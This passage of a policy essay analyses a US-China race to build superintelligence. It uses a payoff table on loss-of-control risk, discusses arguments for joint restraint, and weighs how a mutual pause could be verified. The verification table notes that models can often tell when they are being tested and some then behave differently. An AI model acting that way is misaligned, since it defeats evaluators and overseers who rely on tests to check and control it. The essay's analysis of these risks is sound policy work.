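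The danger of losing control changes the two-player example. In the version where a state does best by being the only one to build, both sides build. Now suppose that each state that builds has a 20 per cent chance of losing control, an outcome worth −10 to both states.

| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 4 | −2 |
| State builds | 2 | −0.4 |

A state that is sure its rival will hold back now does better to hold back too, which was not true before. If it is unsure, it should hold back when it puts the chance of the rival's restraint above 44 per cent (4/9). Even a risk of 7 per cent would be enough to make restraint the better choice when the rival holds back. If the rival is certain to build, the state still does better by building. Restraint would be better whatever the rival does if a race were much more dangerous than a single builder, for example if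 the risk were 10 per cent with one builder and 30 per cent with two.

Both governments have to believe in the danger. If one thinks the risk is zero, it will build whatever the other does, and if the other knows this, it will build too under the payoffs in the table. Xi warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026 and said a month later that AI must always remain under human control. Yet his government rejected calls to slow down, and Chen wrote of threats to China's "political, institutional, and ideological security", so Chinese officials may partly mean control by the Communist Party. Trump has publicly dismissed the danger. Either government can issue a warning without giving anything up, so accepting a limit on its own developers would be better evidence that it was afraid.

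In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to build superintelligence is self-defeating if the assumptions behind it are true. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally. A rival that expected to be defenceless if it lost would have reason to attack or sabotage the leader's programme first. The leader, afraid of being overtaken, would rush safety work on a system that could defeat a great power and perhaps its own makers. A government that won would have power its own citizens could not resist, which could end democracy at home. All three dangers grow with the military advantage that is the reason to race. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer joint restraint if they could trust each other to keep to it.

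Rendall and colleagues agree that racing is a mistake but doubt that the rival would attack, because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the programme. They think war would become more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

Aschenbrenner replies that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to work on safety and then negotiate from strength. This strategy, which is close to Amodei's plan, depends on the leader being willing to use its lead that way, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that Trump's government cares enough about safety to do so. It also assumes that China would accept the terms.

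A rival that will build whatever the other state does is a harder problem for Katzke and Futerman. They show that two states do worse if both race than if both hold back, but not that one should hold back alone, and according to the table, it should not. The decision to hold back then depends on whether each state can tell what the other is doing.

### What could be verified

Anthropic said in June 2026 that a pause by a single laboratory would achieve much less than a joint one. Fudan University describes the company's proposal as a collective pause that would require effective verification and participation by both the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement under which the two countries would lead a coalition to restrict dangerous research and the scale of AI training, while leaving current applications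 available. The table lists what such an agreement might limit.

| Limit | What outsiders could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of advanced chips | Factory sales, large data centres and their power supply | Smuggled chips, and no view of what the chips compute |
| Size of training runs | Data centre records, if inspectors have access | Developers can split work between sites or find methods that need fewer chips |
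| Capabilities of finished models | Tests by independent evaluators | Models can often tell when someone is testing them, and some then behave differently |
| Research on self-improving AI | The work of staff, if evaluators sit among them | A small team can work in secret |

Chips are the easiest to check. Like the radars that the ABM Treaty limited, large data centres take time to build and are hard to hide, so the other side would have some warning of a breach. But a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show whether it is training a superintelligence or serving advertisements, just as photographs of silos did not show how many warheads each missile carried. Rendall and colleagues also expect that better methods will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so a limit on chips would be only a temporary solution.

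Amodei's embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, could see much more. They could tell the American public whether Anthropic was keeping its promises, but Beijing would have to trust an American organisation or send its own people. In return, it would have to admit foreigners to Chinese laboratories. Stalin refused such access in 1946, and neither the American nor the Chinese government has offered it.

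There may be little time to work out how to verify a deal. *The Scramble*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that an emergency will force a US president to seek a deal with China using whatever verification methods exist at the time. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* proposes that the UN General Assembly start work on verification before the next major advance, drawing on arms control methods that work between rivals.

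Some cooperation needs hardly any verification. The United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have harmed Americans too. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share methods of controlling AI for the same reason. But Hatz's review cites Jeffrey Ding's finding that sharing complex safety technology requires a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing secrets. It also cites a model by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues in which safety work can increase the danger if it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

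Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes that each country reduce the risks of its own AI for its own security, whatever the other does. This "AI safety in parallel" would need no treaty or inspectors, but it would leave each side just as afraid of falling behind.
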